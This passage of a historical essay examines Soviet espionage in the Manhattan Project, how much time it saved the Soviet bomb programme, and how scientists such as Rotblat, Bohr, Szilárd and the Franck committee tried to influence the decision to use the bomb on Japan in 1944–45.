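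Closing the colloquium would have kept Fuchs, the project's worst spy, from learning some of what other groups were doing, but he needed the core of the design for his own work. A stricter background check that refused everyone with a communist past could have excluded him, but it would also have excluded Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director. Oppenheimer had given money to communist causes, and his wife and brother had been party members. An Army investigator reported in June 1943 that he might still be connected with the party. The next month Groves ordered that Oppenheimer be cleared because he was "absolutely essential to the project".

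Theodore Hall graduated from Harvard at 18 and was the youngest scientist at Los Alamos. At 19 he decided to help the Soviet Union, and in October 1944 he gave it a description of the implosion bomb and of methods for purifying plutonium. But in Ord's chronology, the idea of implosion reached the Soviet programme only in March 1945, so Hall's material may have taken months to get to anyone who could use it. The material was probably most valuable as a check on what Fuchs supplied, since neither man knew about the other.

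In old age Hall said he had wanted to preserve a balance of power. Wellerstein finds this explanation too tidy for a teenager and suspects that ego had a good deal to do with it. By the 1950s the FBI had a fairly good idea of what Hall had done, but it lacked the evidence for a clean prosecution. The public learned his name in 1995, when the US government released the decoded Soviet cables known as Venona.

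Hall had had little time to acquire a suspicious past. Strict compartmentalisation would have been more likely to limit the damage from Hall than from Fuchs, because a junior physicist could have done useful work without learning how the whole bomb fitted together. His case is the strongest example of the harm done by Oppenheimer's openness.

David Greenglass, an Army machinist, arrived at Los Alamos in August 1944 and worked on the explosive lenses, shaped charges that focused the blast inward on the plutonium. The Soviets recruited him that November with the help of his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, who belonged to a circle of New York communists. In September 1945 Greenglass passed on details of the lenses and the initiator, a small device at the centre of the bomb.

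As a technician, Greenglass could not attend the colloquium. He knew only part of the bomb's design, which was the aim of compartmentalisation. But that part was more useful to Soviet designers because they already had the whole design from Fuchs and Hall. A check on his relatives might have kept him out of the project.

He was caught because the Soviets had broken the rule themselves by using Gold as a courier to both Fuchs and Greenglass. After Fuchs confessed, the FBI arrested Gold, and Gold led it to Greenglass in June 1950. Rosenberg was in custody by July. Hall had used other couriers, so Gold could tell the FBI nothing about him.

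**George Koval** was a US citizen whom the Soviets had recruited by 1939, while he was living in their country, so like Fuchs he was already a Soviet agent when he joined the project. In 1944 he became a radiation safety officer at Oak Ridge, which gave him access to areas closed to production workers. He passed on details of the bomb's initiator, probably in 1945. His motives are less well documented than those of Fuchs or Hall. He left for the Soviet Union before anyone could arrest him, and most Americans first heard of him in 2007, when Vladimir Putin awarded him a posthumous medal.

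Koval's case is the clearest failure of vetting. Security staff made extra checks on scientists and technicians who had recently come from abroad, but mainly on those from Axis-controlled territory. An investigator who learned that Koval had lived in the Soviet Union would have had good reason to keep him out.

**Oscar Seborer** was an electrical engineering student whom the Army sent to Oak Ridge and then, in December 1944, to Los Alamos. He worked on the circuits that fired the implosion bomb's detonators and helped prepare its first test. In *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (2019), Klehr and Haynes used FBI files to identify him as the fourth Soviet spy at the laboratory. He came from a family of communists, and two of his brothers appear to have belonged to the same spy ring.

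Nobody knows exactly what Seborer gave away. In 1955 Isidore Needleman, a lawyer who had acted as intermediary, told a friend who was an FBI informant that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb". But the KGB had reported in a 1947 message that the group had hardly been used. Klehr and Haynes suggest that Seborer may have worked earlier for Soviet military intelligence, and note that Moscow decorated him in 1964. A newspaper reported in 2020 that he had known more than the other three spies, but Carr found nothing in the laboratory's records to support this and concluded that Seborer had only a limited view of the project.

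Vetting eventually flagged Seborer as a security risk, but too late. In 1949 his commanding officer at a Navy laboratory recommended removing him, and he left the country in 1951. The FBI learned in 1955 that he was a spy. It could not investigate openly without exposing its informant, who was also reporting on the leadership of the American Communist Party.

The list is probably incomplete, and writers have also added names that don't belong on it. Ord includes "Perseus", an unknown physicist who supposedly passed on 237 summaries of secret papers in 1943. According to Klehr and Haynes, Russian intelligence invented Perseus in the 1990s to protect Hall, who was still alive. If the summaries were real, someone else supplied them.

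### What Beria and Kurchatov did with the material

Lavrentiy Beria, the head of Stalin's secret police, distrusted the first reports. According to Cook's *Radioactive Leak*, Beria thought the British and Americans were probably trying to lure the Soviet Union into an expensive dead end. The material became useful only when someone who understood it could judge it, as Igor Kurchatov did from 1943.

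Kurchatov found two things in the intelligence that his physicists had missed. The first was that the Americans and British were using natural uranium in their reactors. Soviet physicists had considered only reactors in which uranium and moderator were mixed evenly, and had calculated that these needed enriched uranium. After learning otherwise, they considered uneven arrangements and almost immediately found the right one, a lattice of uranium lumps spaced through the moderator. The second was that a reactor would produce plutonium, which would work in a bomb. Competent physicists could use both findings without a stolen blueprint, because they now knew what to investigate.

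The volume of intelligence grew quickly. One batch in 1944 came to about 3,000 pages, and a Soviet estimate after the war put the total at 10,000. Very few scientists saw any of it. David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb describes how Kurchatov passed on ideas without revealing their source, and how Beria used the intelligence to check his scientists' results. Beria also needed physicists to repeat the work in the documents before he could be sure they were genuine. The Soviet programme therefore still had to do most of the experiments, but it saved the time that other programmes lost on approaches that failed.

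The Soviets got some of their best material legally, from the Smyth Report. Groves expected scientists to talk once they left the project, so he commissioned the report to mark what they could say in public. The Army released it on 12 August 1945. It covered isotope separation, reactors and plutonium, but left out implosion. The Soviets used it mainly to confirm what their spies had sent. The first version also contained a sentence on reactor poisoning, in which some fission products absorb neutrons and hinder the chain reaction. The editors had meant to keep this secret and cut the sentence from the second version. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line, noticed the omission and realised that the subject was important.

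The plutonium implosion bomb that the Soviet Union tested on 29 August 1949 was a copy of the American design. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, acknowledged this publicly in the early 1990s. His laboratory was also developing a lighter, more powerful design of its own, which it tested in 1951. It chose to copy the American bomb first because Stalin wanted a bomb quickly, failure under Beria was dangerous, and the American design was known to work. Soviet engineers still had to produce the plutonium, cast the explosives and build every part themselves.

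### How much time the spies saved

American forecasts of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb differed widely. In September 1944 Bush and Conant warned Stimson that a technically capable country could catch up in three or four years. In May 1945 Groves expected the Soviet Union to need about twenty years. A month later *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), a memorandum by seven Met Lab scientists, estimated that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. In July 1949 the CIA estimated that the most probable date was mid-1953 and the earliest possible date mid-1950. It repeated the estimate on 20 September, three weeks after the first Soviet test.

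The first Soviet test came 49 months after the first American one, so the scientists' estimates were close and Groves's was far off. Groves was wrong partly because he counted on a shortage of ore and on what he saw as the backwardness of Soviet industry. Franck and colleagues had already argued that a country covering a fifth of the world's land was very unlikely to have no large uranium deposits. They also argued that Soviet physicists already understood the basic facts in 1940.

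But the scientists did not know about the spies, so their forecast was partly lucky. Ord reports that historians often put the time saved by espionage at one to two years. Richard Rhodes, a historian of the project, estimates two, and Holloway's estimate is similar. On these estimates, the Soviet test would have come in 1950 or 1951 without the spies, which is later than Bush and Conant expected but much earlier than Groves did.

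Rhodes's reasoning depends mainly on plutonium. The Soviets learned of its value in March 1943, and without spies they would have learned of it from the Smyth Report in August 1945, so this piece of intelligence saved them at most 29 months. The real saving was probably smaller, because Kurchatov knew what to build long before he had the means to build it. In 1943 the Soviet programme had about 20 scientists and only a couple of tonnes of uranium, while a graphite reactor needed around 50 tonnes.

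A similar argument applies to the most famous secret, the bomb design. The design reached Moscow in 1945, but the first large Soviet reactor for making plutonium did not start until June 1948. Without Fuchs's documents, Soviet designers would still have had several years to work on implosion while others built the plants. The documents also removed a serious risk of failure at the end, which may have mattered more to Stalin than any time they saved.

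Uranium mattered about as much to the Soviet bomb as spying did. In 1945 Soviet troops and specialists searched Germany for it, and Kurchatov later said that what they found had brought his first reactor forward by about a year. The lower estimate of the time saved by all the espionage is also a year, though having the reactor sooner may not have brought the bomb forward by the same amount.

British scientists had worked inside the Manhattan Project, and Fuchs returned to Britain to work on its bomb. These scientists had openly learned most of what the Soviets had to steal, yet Britain tested its first bomb in 1952, three years after the Soviet Union. Knowledge alone was not enough to produce a bomb quickly. The Soviet government also gave its project first claim on labour and materials, and used prisoners as workers, which a British government could not match.

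Before August 1945, any government that paid for a bomb programme risked spending a fortune on something impossible. Hiroshima showed that an atomic bomb could work, and Stalin expanded the Soviet programme at once. The Soviet Union did not need spies to learn that a bomb was possible, and no system of compartmentalisation could have kept this secret after the United States used the weapon.

### Did the leaks make the world more dangerous?

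Judge Irving Kaufman made the most famous case against the spies in April 1951, when he sentenced Julius Rosenberg and his wife Ethel to death. He told them that they had given the Soviets the bomb "years before our best scientists predicted" and had thereby caused the Korean War. He was wrong about the predictions, since Bush, Conant and the Met Lab scientists had predicted almost exactly how long the Soviets would take. Rosenberg's network also gave the Soviets much less information about the bomb than Fuchs did.

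The claim about Korea is harder to dismiss. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950 with Stalin's approval, ten months after the Soviet test. If spying sped up the Soviet bomb by even a year, then without it Stalin would have had to decide on the invasion before he had a tested bomb, and he might have been more cautious. But by then the communists had also won in China, and American combat troops had left South Korea. The bomb may have encouraged him, but it is difficult to show that it was decisive.

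Hall argued in his defence that a monopoly was dangerous in itself, because the only country with the bomb could use it, or threaten to, without fearing nuclear retaliation. The United States had shown that it would use the bomb, but it did not do so again during its four-year monopoly, even when the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948. Defenders of the spies can reply that the American stockpile was small for most of that time, and that restraint might not have lasted as the stockpile grew.

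Both arguments are somewhat weaker if the time saved was only a year or two. The American monopoly would have ended by the early 1950s anyway, and the first Soviet test did not give Stalin an arsenal to match the American one. But the early date did change American policy. In January 1950, five months after the test, Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue, over the objections of a scientific advisory committee chaired by Oppenheimer. The United States tested a fusion device in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion the following year.

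## 1944 to early June 1945: scientists' choices as Germany fell, and who was consulted

Fear of a German bomb brought many of the physicists into the Manhattan Project and helped persuade the government to pay for it. In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, Walker finds it hard to imagine the United States spending so much on such a futuristic weapon without credible reports of a German project. By the end of 1944 the Manhattan Project's leaders knew that Germany was years behind. They carried on at full speed, and Groves tried to stop the news from spreading among the scientists.

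### What the Alsos Mission found

The evidence came from the Alsos Mission, a team of soldiers and scientists that Groves sent into Europe behind the Allied armies to find out how far the Germans had got. Boris Pash, an Army counterintelligence officer, commanded it, and the physicist Samuel Goudsmit led its scientists. The mission's best target was the University of Strasbourg, where several German nuclear physicists had taken posts. Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, describes how Pash entered the city on 25 November 1944 and found the physicists' homes empty. The next day he bluffed his way into a laboratory at the city's hospital and found several of them dressed as medical staff.

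The prisoners revealed nothing, but they had left thousands of papers behind. Goudsmit arrived on 3 December and began to read them. Many were ordinary letters between colleagues, with no secrecy markings. He learned from the papers that the Germans had only recently begun their reactor work as of August 1944, and that they had not separated a useful amount of uranium-235. He judged that they had got about as far as the Americans had in 1940.

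Goudsmit took the news to Bush, who was visiting France. Eisenhower's chief of staff then asked Bush whether the Allies should hurry the attack on Germany, even if that meant heavier casualties, to finish the war before Hitler had a bomb. Bush replied that Eisenhower could take another couple of years if he needed them. Later that month Moe Berg, an American intelligence agent, attended a lecture by Heisenberg in Zurich with a pistol in his pocket and orders to shoot him if Germany seemed close to a bomb. Berg walked back from dinner with Heisenberg and decided not to shoot him.

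The British may have known much earlier. Arnold Kramish's 1986 book *The Griffin* says that the spy Paul Rosbaud reported Germany's decision to give up on a bomb in 1942. But the conference abstract *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects* calls Kramish's evidence thin.

The people who heard about Strasbourg at once were mostly generals, intelligence officers and science administrators. In a comment on Wellerstein's (2012) blog post *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, Groves's biographer Robert Norris wrote that Groves was convinced by early December and tried to limit the news to keep the scientists working. It is unclear how many of them heard it anyway. Robert Wilson, who led the research division at Los Alamos, remembered that "at the end of the war" he and his colleagues understood how little the Germans had done.

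The Alsos Mission also continued after it had served its original purpose. Groves's intelligence aide, Robert Furman, had planned to close it once it was clear that Germany had made no progress. Instead the Army gave it more staff and equipment in January 1945, and its main task became keeping German uranium, laboratories and physicists out of Soviet hands.

### Why the work did not stop

Japan, the bomb's new target, had never been a rival in the race to build one. According to Houghton, American intelligence had made no great effort to look for a Japanese bomb because it believed that Japan lacked the necessary uranium and industry and had too few nuclear physicists. A bomb for use against Japan therefore could not be a deterrent. Wellerstein, quoted in the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, describes a gradual shift from building a deterrent to building a first-strike weapon. He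 thinks that histories that overlook this shift make scientists such as Szilárd appear to have changed their minds, when the project's goals had changed instead.

*Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) quotes Groves's note of a conversation with the Under Secretary of War on 27 March 1945 about whether anyone was reluctant to use the bomb. The two men agreed that Germany's defeat would "remove the race element from the picture" but not the need to go ahead. Groves added that holding back at that point would make a mess of everything, including the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work. Four weeks later, his *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (Groves, 1945) gave the bomb's new purpose as winning the present war more quickly, "with a saving in American lives and treasure".

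This purpose made speed more important. A deterrent against Germany only had to be ready before Germany had a bomb, but a weapon meant to shorten the war with Japan became less useful with every week of delay, and would be useless for that purpose if Japan surrendered first. Officials also had to justify the project's spending. One War Department official predicted that if the project failed, Congress would not "investigate anything else". James Byrnes, who ran the Office of War Mobilization, warned Roosevelt in March 1945 that failure would bring relentless investigation.

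Some planners had considered Japan long before this. Makhijani (1995), in *“Always” the target?*, cites the minutes of a Military Policy Committee meeting on 5 May 1943, which Bush and Conant attended. Members generally thought that the best use of the first bomb would be against Japanese warships in the harbour at Truk, in the Pacific. They reasoned that if the bomb failed to explode, it would sink in deep water, and that the Japanese were less likely than the Germans to learn from it. Later that year the project chose the B-29 to carry the bomb, though the Air Force never intended to use the B-29 in Europe.

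Makhijani showed the minutes to surviving scientists in 1995. Hans Bethe, the chief theorist at Los Alamos, was amazed. He had believed until the German surrender that Germany was the first target, and Glenn Seaborg remembered much the same. The minutes are weak evidence of a settled plan, since nobody knew in 1943 when the bomb would be ready or when the war would end, and Makhijani calls the discussion a "blue-sky exercise". But he found no sign of comparable planning for an attack on Germany. Two science administrators therefore knew something about the bomb's likely use that Bethe did not. Makhijani asks how many physicists would have left had they known, which nobody can now answer.

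### Rotblat leaves and Wilson calls a meeting

One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project. Rotblat, a Pole, had come to Los Alamos with the British team early in 1944 because he wanted the Allies to have a deterrent against a German bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an article he published in 1985, he recalled Groves saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, because thousands of Russians were dying every day in the war against Germany, but he stayed until the end of the year. In an interview, he said that James Chadwick, the head of the British team, had told him about an intelligence report that the Germans were not working on a bomb, and that he asked to leave a few days later.

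Security officers responded with a thick dossier that accused Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. The agents had included dates, so he could prove that the conversations they reported had never happened. The chief of intelligence conceded that the dossier was worthless but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. As a cover story, they agreed he would say he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

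Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, argues that Rotblat was also pushed to leave. As Wellerstein reports the argument, Chadwick was caught in a quarrel between Groves and the British over French scientists who wanted to return to Paris and see Joliot-Curie, by then a known communist. Chadwick could simplify matters by removing everyone who was not British from his team, and Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish nationality. Rotblat once warned that his own account left out personal matters of some importance. Both explanations could be true, since Chadwick may have been glad to grant a request that Rotblat made on principle.

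Whatever his reasons, his departure put no pressure on anyone, because his colleagues did not hear his argument and the public did not learn of it for forty years. By contrast, several researchers who have resigned from AI labs in recent years explained their reasons immediately.

Rotblat later gave several reasons why others stayed. The most common was curiosity about whether the theory would work, and these scientists thought the debate about use could wait until after the test. Some expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and were willing to wait until peace came. Others agreed with him but feared for their careers. He thought these groups were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide. This was his own impression, partly formed decades later, and it doesn't account for how few of them had someone like Chadwick to tell them about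 Germany. But Feynman, who had no obvious reason to support Rotblat's view, admitted late in life that in the rush he had forgotten to think about why he had joined.

Wilson, who had been a pacifist before the war, tried to start the debate inside the laboratory. In the Nuclear Museum's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, recorded in 1982, he described putting up notices for a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget", a title that mocked the solemn lectures he had heard at Princeton. Oppenheimer warned him that he would get in trouble with the security officers. Wilson replied that the meeting was none of their business and invited Oppenheimer to come. About twenty people gathered in the cold cyclotron building and asked why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was practically won. The date is disputed, and Wilson could only place it between January and April 1945.

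Oppenheimer dominated the discussion. He pointed out that delegates would soon meet in San Francisco to set up the United Nations, and argued that they could not plan properly for peace without knowing about the bomb. Wilson and his friends also suspected that the military would keep the weapon secret after the war unless someone had shown it to the world. They agreed to finish the bomb and demonstrate it so that those planning the peace could take it into account.

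The argument turned a reason for doubt into a reason for haste, and it was sound if its premises were accepted. But its deadline was the San Francisco conference, which opened on 25 April and ended in late June, before the first test on 16 July. It also did not support dropping the bomb on a city. Wilson favoured a demonstration, possibly because he had heard the idea in Chicago, where he travelled about once a month as a courier. He was authorised to carry technical information, but nobody stopped him from passing on political opinions in both directions.

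### Bohr's approach to Churchill and Roosevelt

Niels Bohr had much better access than Wilson. He had escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943, and the British had flown him out of Sweden and attached him to their atomic mission. Oppenheimer described what followed in a 1964 lecture, which Meade (2023) edited as *J. Robert Oppenheimer*.

Bohr expected the alliance with the Soviet Union to break down after the war and an arms race to follow. He wanted someone with Roosevelt's authority to speak privately to Stalin before the bomb was ready. The Allies would offer full cooperation in atomic science and industry, and in return every country would give the others access to anything that might threaten the world's security. Timing mattered most to him, because an offer that was friendly while the bomb was still a prospect would look like coercion later.

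John Anderson, the British minister responsible for atomic research, took up Bohr's case in London, and Felix Frankfurter, a US Supreme Court justice, did so in Washington. Roosevelt listened to Frankfurter with interest early in 1944. Churchill was harder to convince. He met Bohr that spring with his scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, but Cherwell had not prepared Churchill for the meeting, and Bohr hardly got a chance to speak. Bohr tried again in *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (Bohr, 1944), dated 22 May, which reported on the American work and how it might affect relations between countries. In late August, Bohr had a long talk with Roosevelt and came away greatly encouraged.

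A few weeks later, on 18 or 19 September, Churchill and Roosevelt initialled a short memorandum at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York. They rejected a suggestion to tell the world about the bomb with a view to international control, and agreed to keep it in the utmost secrecy. Once a bomb existed, they might use it on Japan "after mature consideration", with a warning that attacks would continue until the country surrendered. The Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill “Tube Alloys” Deal* includes a third clause, in which they ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities and steps to ensure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

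Oppenheimer thought that Roosevelt and Churchill had misunderstood Bohr, who wanted to tell Stalin about the bomb, not the world. British officials soon persuaded Churchill's government that the suspicions about Bohr were nonsense, but Bohr had lost his access to Roosevelt. Einstein suggested that he and Bohr approach leading scientists in other countries, but Bohr refused to break the wartime security rules. In March 1945 Bohr wrote another memorandum for Roosevelt, who died on 12 April. Oppenheimer never learned whether Roosevelt had read it.

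The rebuff did little to protect the secret, since Soviet agents were already reporting on the project to Moscow. Even so, Bohr's plan probably would not have worked. Oppenheimer, who admired it, knew of nothing in Stalin's behaviour that offered "any shred of hope".

The Hyde Park memorandum also shows how few people took part in decisions at this level. After Roosevelt's death, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy, so Stimson had to ask the British for one. Churchill enclosed a photograph of the memorandum in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, and a trusted officer flew out with it.

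### Other warnings from inside the project

Bush and Conant also wanted international control, and they had direct access to Secretary of War Stimson. In their memoranda of 30 September 1944, they warned him how soon other countries could catch up. They proposed publishing the science after the first bomb was demonstrated, and giving an international body the right to inspect laboratories and military sites. They wrote that the demonstration might take place over enemy territory or in the United States, followed by a warning to Japan. Oppenheimer later said that Bohr differed from such men mainly in wanting to act in time, and in wanting statesmen rather than committees to do it.

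Scientists at the Met Lab had time to think about the postwar world. In November 1944 a committee led by Zay Jeffries, a metallurgist from General Electric, and including Fermi and Franck gave Compton the "Prospectus on Nucleonics", also known as the Jeffries Report. Most of the report dealt with peacetime research and industry, but a section on politics called for an international administration with police powers over the means of atomic warfare. Younger staff held their own seminars, although the Army had ordered them to meet only in twos and threes. According to Byers, one of them, John Simpson, did not know that Franck and Szilárd were already discussing the same questions.

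Szilárd tried to reach Roosevelt, as he had in 1939. In March 1945 he wrote a memorandum for the President which argued that the bomb's role after the war would matter far more than its use during the war. He foresaw that an enemy could smuggle bombs into American cities by sea and truck and set them off later. Einstein wrote to ask Roosevelt to meet Szilárd, but the letter was still unopened on Roosevelt's desk when the President died.

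Szilárd then used a contact in Kansas City to approach Truman, whose staff sent him to Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State. In late May, Szilárd travelled to South Carolina with Harold Urey and Walter Bartky, a Met Lab colleague, and tried to interest Byrnes in an international agreement. By Szilárd's account, Byrnes was worried about Soviet control of Poland, Romania and Hungary and thought that an American bomb would make the Russians "more manageable". Szilárd thought it would do the opposite and start an arms race.

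Byrnes was one of the most influential people Szilárd could have reached. He was Truman's representative on the committee that made its recommendation on the bomb a few days after they spoke. Their conversation made no difference. Szilárd went on to Washington and tried to persuade Oppenheimer that the bomb should not be used on Japanese cities, but Oppenheimer disagreed.

### Scientists help to choose the cities

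By then another group, the Target Committee, had already picked the targets. Groves had set it up in the spring of 1945 with Air Force officers and project scientists. The mathematician John von Neumann handled its calculations, and the British physicist William Penney worked on the size of the burst, the expected damage and the distance at which people would die.

The Nuclear Museum's *The Interim Committee* (2014) lists six options then under consideration, including support for an invasion, a demonstration before observers, an attack on a military target, and an attack on a city with or without warning. The Target Committee's criteria fitted only the attacks on a city. The committee looked for important targets in urban areas more than three miles across that blast would damage effectively and that conventional bombers were unlikely to attack before August. Groves explained that an undamaged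 city would make it possible to measure the bomb's effects accurately. Such cities were becoming scarce because the Air Force planned to destroy all of Japan's major cities by the end of the year.

On 10 May the committee recommended Kyoto, Hiroshima, Yokohama, the arsenal at Kokura, and Niigata, and gave the first two the highest priority. Its members wanted the greatest psychological effect on Japan and a first use spectacular enough for other countries to recognise the weapon's importance. Kyoto appealed to them because it was an intellectual centre whose people were "more apt to appreciate the significance of such a weapon as the gadget".

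Secretary of War Stimson refused to have Kyoto bombed, overruling a recommendation that scientists had helped to write. He told Groves that the city was the former capital and a centre of Japanese culture, and it came off the target list. Nagasaki joined the list only at the end of July. Stimson's refusal was the clearest case in these months of someone changing the planned use of the bomb on grounds other than military effect.

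### The Interim Committee

Stimson set up the Interim Committee in early May, with Truman's approval. He chaired it, and his assistant George Harrison was deputy chairman. The other members were Byrnes, Under Secretary of the Navy Ralph Bard, Assistant Secretary of State William Clayton, and the science administrators Bush, Conant and Karl Compton, who was Arthur's brother and the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Groves and Marshall attended several meetings but were not members.

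Sources disagree about the Interim Committee's task. The official remit, as the Nuclear Museum quotes it, covered wartime controls, publicity, and postwar research and legislation, with no mention of using the bomb. The Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb* includes recommendations on wartime use among the committee's duties. Groves later said that its purpose was "not so much to obtain its advice" as to make clear that the War Department had not decided alone. If he was right, the committee existed partly to give civilian approval to a use of the bomb that its creators already expected.

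Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton formed the Interim Committee's Scientific Panel. Officials told them they were completely free to present their views on any part of the subject and could tell their colleagues that the committee existed. The panel was the only formal route from the project's working scientists to the policymakers. But Stimson had chosen its members, who were all project leaders and included no dissenters from Chicago.

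The panel met the committee on 31 May, and much of the discussion concerned the years after the war. Oppenheimer said a far more powerful hydrogen bomb was possible. Lawrence wanted the country to build a large stockpile. Oppenheimer also favoured a free exchange of information on peaceful uses. Marshall, the most senior soldier present, went further and suggested inviting two Soviet scientists to the first test. Byrnes opposed sharing anything with the Soviet Union. Most of those present wanted to protect the American monopoly for the time being, though they accepted it could not last.

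Lawrence raised the idea of a demonstration over lunch, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Interim Committee Report*. He later estimated that the conversation lasted about ten minutes. His companions objected that the bomb might be a dud, that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and that a demonstration would waste the shock of a surprise attack. The objections were serious, but nobody had prepared a plan that might have addressed them, for example by announcing the test only after it had worked.

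Oppenheimer recalled in 1964 that the panel had talked with the committee only about Russia and the future, and that any talk of using the bomb took place outside the formal sessions. His memory was at least incomplete, because the notes of the afternoon session record a discussion of how the bomb would affect Japan's will to fight. According to the notes, Conant also suggested that the best target would be a vital war plant with workers' houses close around it. Eight months earlier, Conant and Bush had told Stimson that the first demonstration might take place in the United States.

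The next day the committee heard from executives of DuPont, Tennessee Eastman, Westinghouse and Union Carbide, the firms that had built and run the plants. The executives strengthened the committee's belief that the Soviet Union was three to ten years behind in production. Then, on Byrnes's motion, the committee agreed to advise Stimson that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, without warning, and "on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes". It left the final choice of target to the military. Byers reports that historians believe Byrnes saw Truman later that day and that the President made his decision then. Stimson briefed Truman formally on 6 June.

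The scientists with access to officials had real influence over how and when the bomb was used. They calculated the blast, helped select the cities, described the kind of target and told officials when the bombs would be ready. Officials rarely asked them whether to use the bomb, and they rarely raised the question themselves. Arthur Compton remembered that its use had seemed "a foregone conclusion" from the start. American bombers had burned much of Tokyo in March, so many of the participants may have seen an atomic attack on a city as a more efficient version of the bombing already under way. The panel examined the alternatives more closely only in mid-June, and found none it could accept.

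On 2 June Compton told the Met Lab's senior staff about the committee. The Department of Energy's account says he reported its conclusions. According to Byers, Compton seems to have left out the advice to use the bomb immediately, though he probably knew of it because his brother was a member. If Byers is right, the Chicago scientists began writing their own advice on the use of the bomb without knowing that the committee had already advised Stimson.

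## June to August 1945: the Franck Report, the Chicago poll and the Szilárd petition

On 4 June 1945, two days after Arthur Compton had told the Met Lab's senior staff about the Interim Committee, James Franck set up a seven-member committee to write to it. The members included Szilárd, Glenn Seaborg and Eugene Rabinowitch. Rabinowitch did the drafting, and they finished the Franck Report on 11 June. He later said that Franck and Szilárd were responsible for the report's emphasis on not using the bomb against Japan, which is now its best-known part.

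### The case against a surprise attack

Franck and colleagues first admitted that they could not speak with authority on national policy. They felt obliged to write anyway because they belonged to a small group of citizens who knew of a danger that the rest of the country was unaware of.

The Franck Report said that keeping its discoveries secret could protect the United States for a few years at most after the war. British scientists already knew as much of the basic science as the Americans did, and the French could soon catch up. Once peace came, the project's own staff would move to various universities and continue closely related research.

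The Franck Report argued that a larger arsenal would not protect the United States either, because an enemy that feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first, perhaps with bombs hidden in American cities. It predicted that in ten years a single bomb might have the force of 20,000 tons of TNT and destroy about three square miles of a city. A country with ten tons of nuclear explosive could then destroy at least 500 square miles, enough to cripple the United States. The only other protection the report identified was to break up the big cities and spread their people and factories across the country, which it acknowledged would be very hard.

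The Franck Report therefore argued that safety depended on an international agreement. It said other governments would want one, since their own cities were in the same danger, and that only a lack of trust could prevent it. The first use of the bomb mattered so much because, if the United States secretly prepared such a weapon and suddenly released it, other countries would doubt that it wanted to abolish the weapon afterwards. The report pointed out that the country had large stocks of poison gas and did not use them, and that polls showed the public would oppose using gas even if it shortened the war with Japan.

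The Franck Report proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of all the United Nations, as the wartime Allies called themselves. The United States could still use the bomb against Japan afterwards if the other Allies and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum telling the Japanese to surrender or to leave a particular area.

The Franck Report also argued that even readers who thought an agreement was impossible should want the United States to delay revealing the bomb. Without an agreement, an arms race was certain, and it would begin in earnest no later than the morning after the world first saw the weapon. American engineers were about to learn how to turn common uranium and thorium into bomb material, which could provide a substantial stockpile in five or six years. Until the bomb was revealed, other countries would have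 to rely on guesswork, "without definite knowledge that the 'thing does work'".

This argument did not depend on trusting Stalin, but the Franck Report acknowledged that it counted against a demonstration as much as against an attack. The report also conceded that waiting might lose the country its lead if Congress would not pay for further work without seeing a result, and that other governments might find out about the secret work and become suspicious.

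The Franck Report was written without knowledge of the Soviet spies, so it overestimated how much time delay would gain. It also underestimated the bomb. It called the first bombs small and inefficient and questioned whether they would break Japan's will to fight. But the test in New Mexico on 16 July released about as much energy as the report had predicted for a bomb in ten years' time. Groves put it at 15,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT or more, in a separate report that Wellerstein reproduces in *The Most Awful Responsibility :: Documents*. Compartmentalisation may explain the underestimate, since the people who calculated the bomb's power worked at Los Alamos.

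The Franck Report offered only preliminary ideas on methods of control. An international board could ration uranium ore, but this would also prevent countries from building nuclear power stations. Or the board could allow unlimited production, track every pound of uranium, and require producers to dilute the pure isotopes so that turning them back into bomb material would take years.

### What the censors inked out

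In January 1946 Rabinowitch asked the Army for permission to publish the report, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed it that May, after the Army had required eight changes. *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) compares these changes with the original. Some were technical. The censor removed references to thorium, which Groves had been secretly trying to buy up. Where the report had called the bomb a million times more destructive than a rocket bomb, the censor wrote "thousand", probably because the higher figure hinted at a hydrogen bomb.

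Other changes had no technical purpose. The censor cut the statement that the way the world learned of the bomb might be fateful, and the warning that a surprise attack might "destroy all our chances of success" in reaching an agreement. The censor also reworded the statement that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone". Ink and typed x's covered another sentence, which Wellerstein read in 2014 from an original in the National Archives. In it, the Franck Report warned that early, unannounced use might lead other nations to "regard us as a nascent Germany", though Wellerstein was not completely sure of the word "nascent". Congress was then debating who should control atomic energy, and Wellerstein suspects that the motives for the cuts were mostly political.

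### The Scientific Panel's answer

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the Nuclear Museum, an aide falsely told him that Secretary of War Stimson was out of town, so he left the report with an assistant. Compton had attached a note complaining that the report did not mention the lives the bomb would probably save, or that without its use the world would have no adequate warning of what another war would be like.

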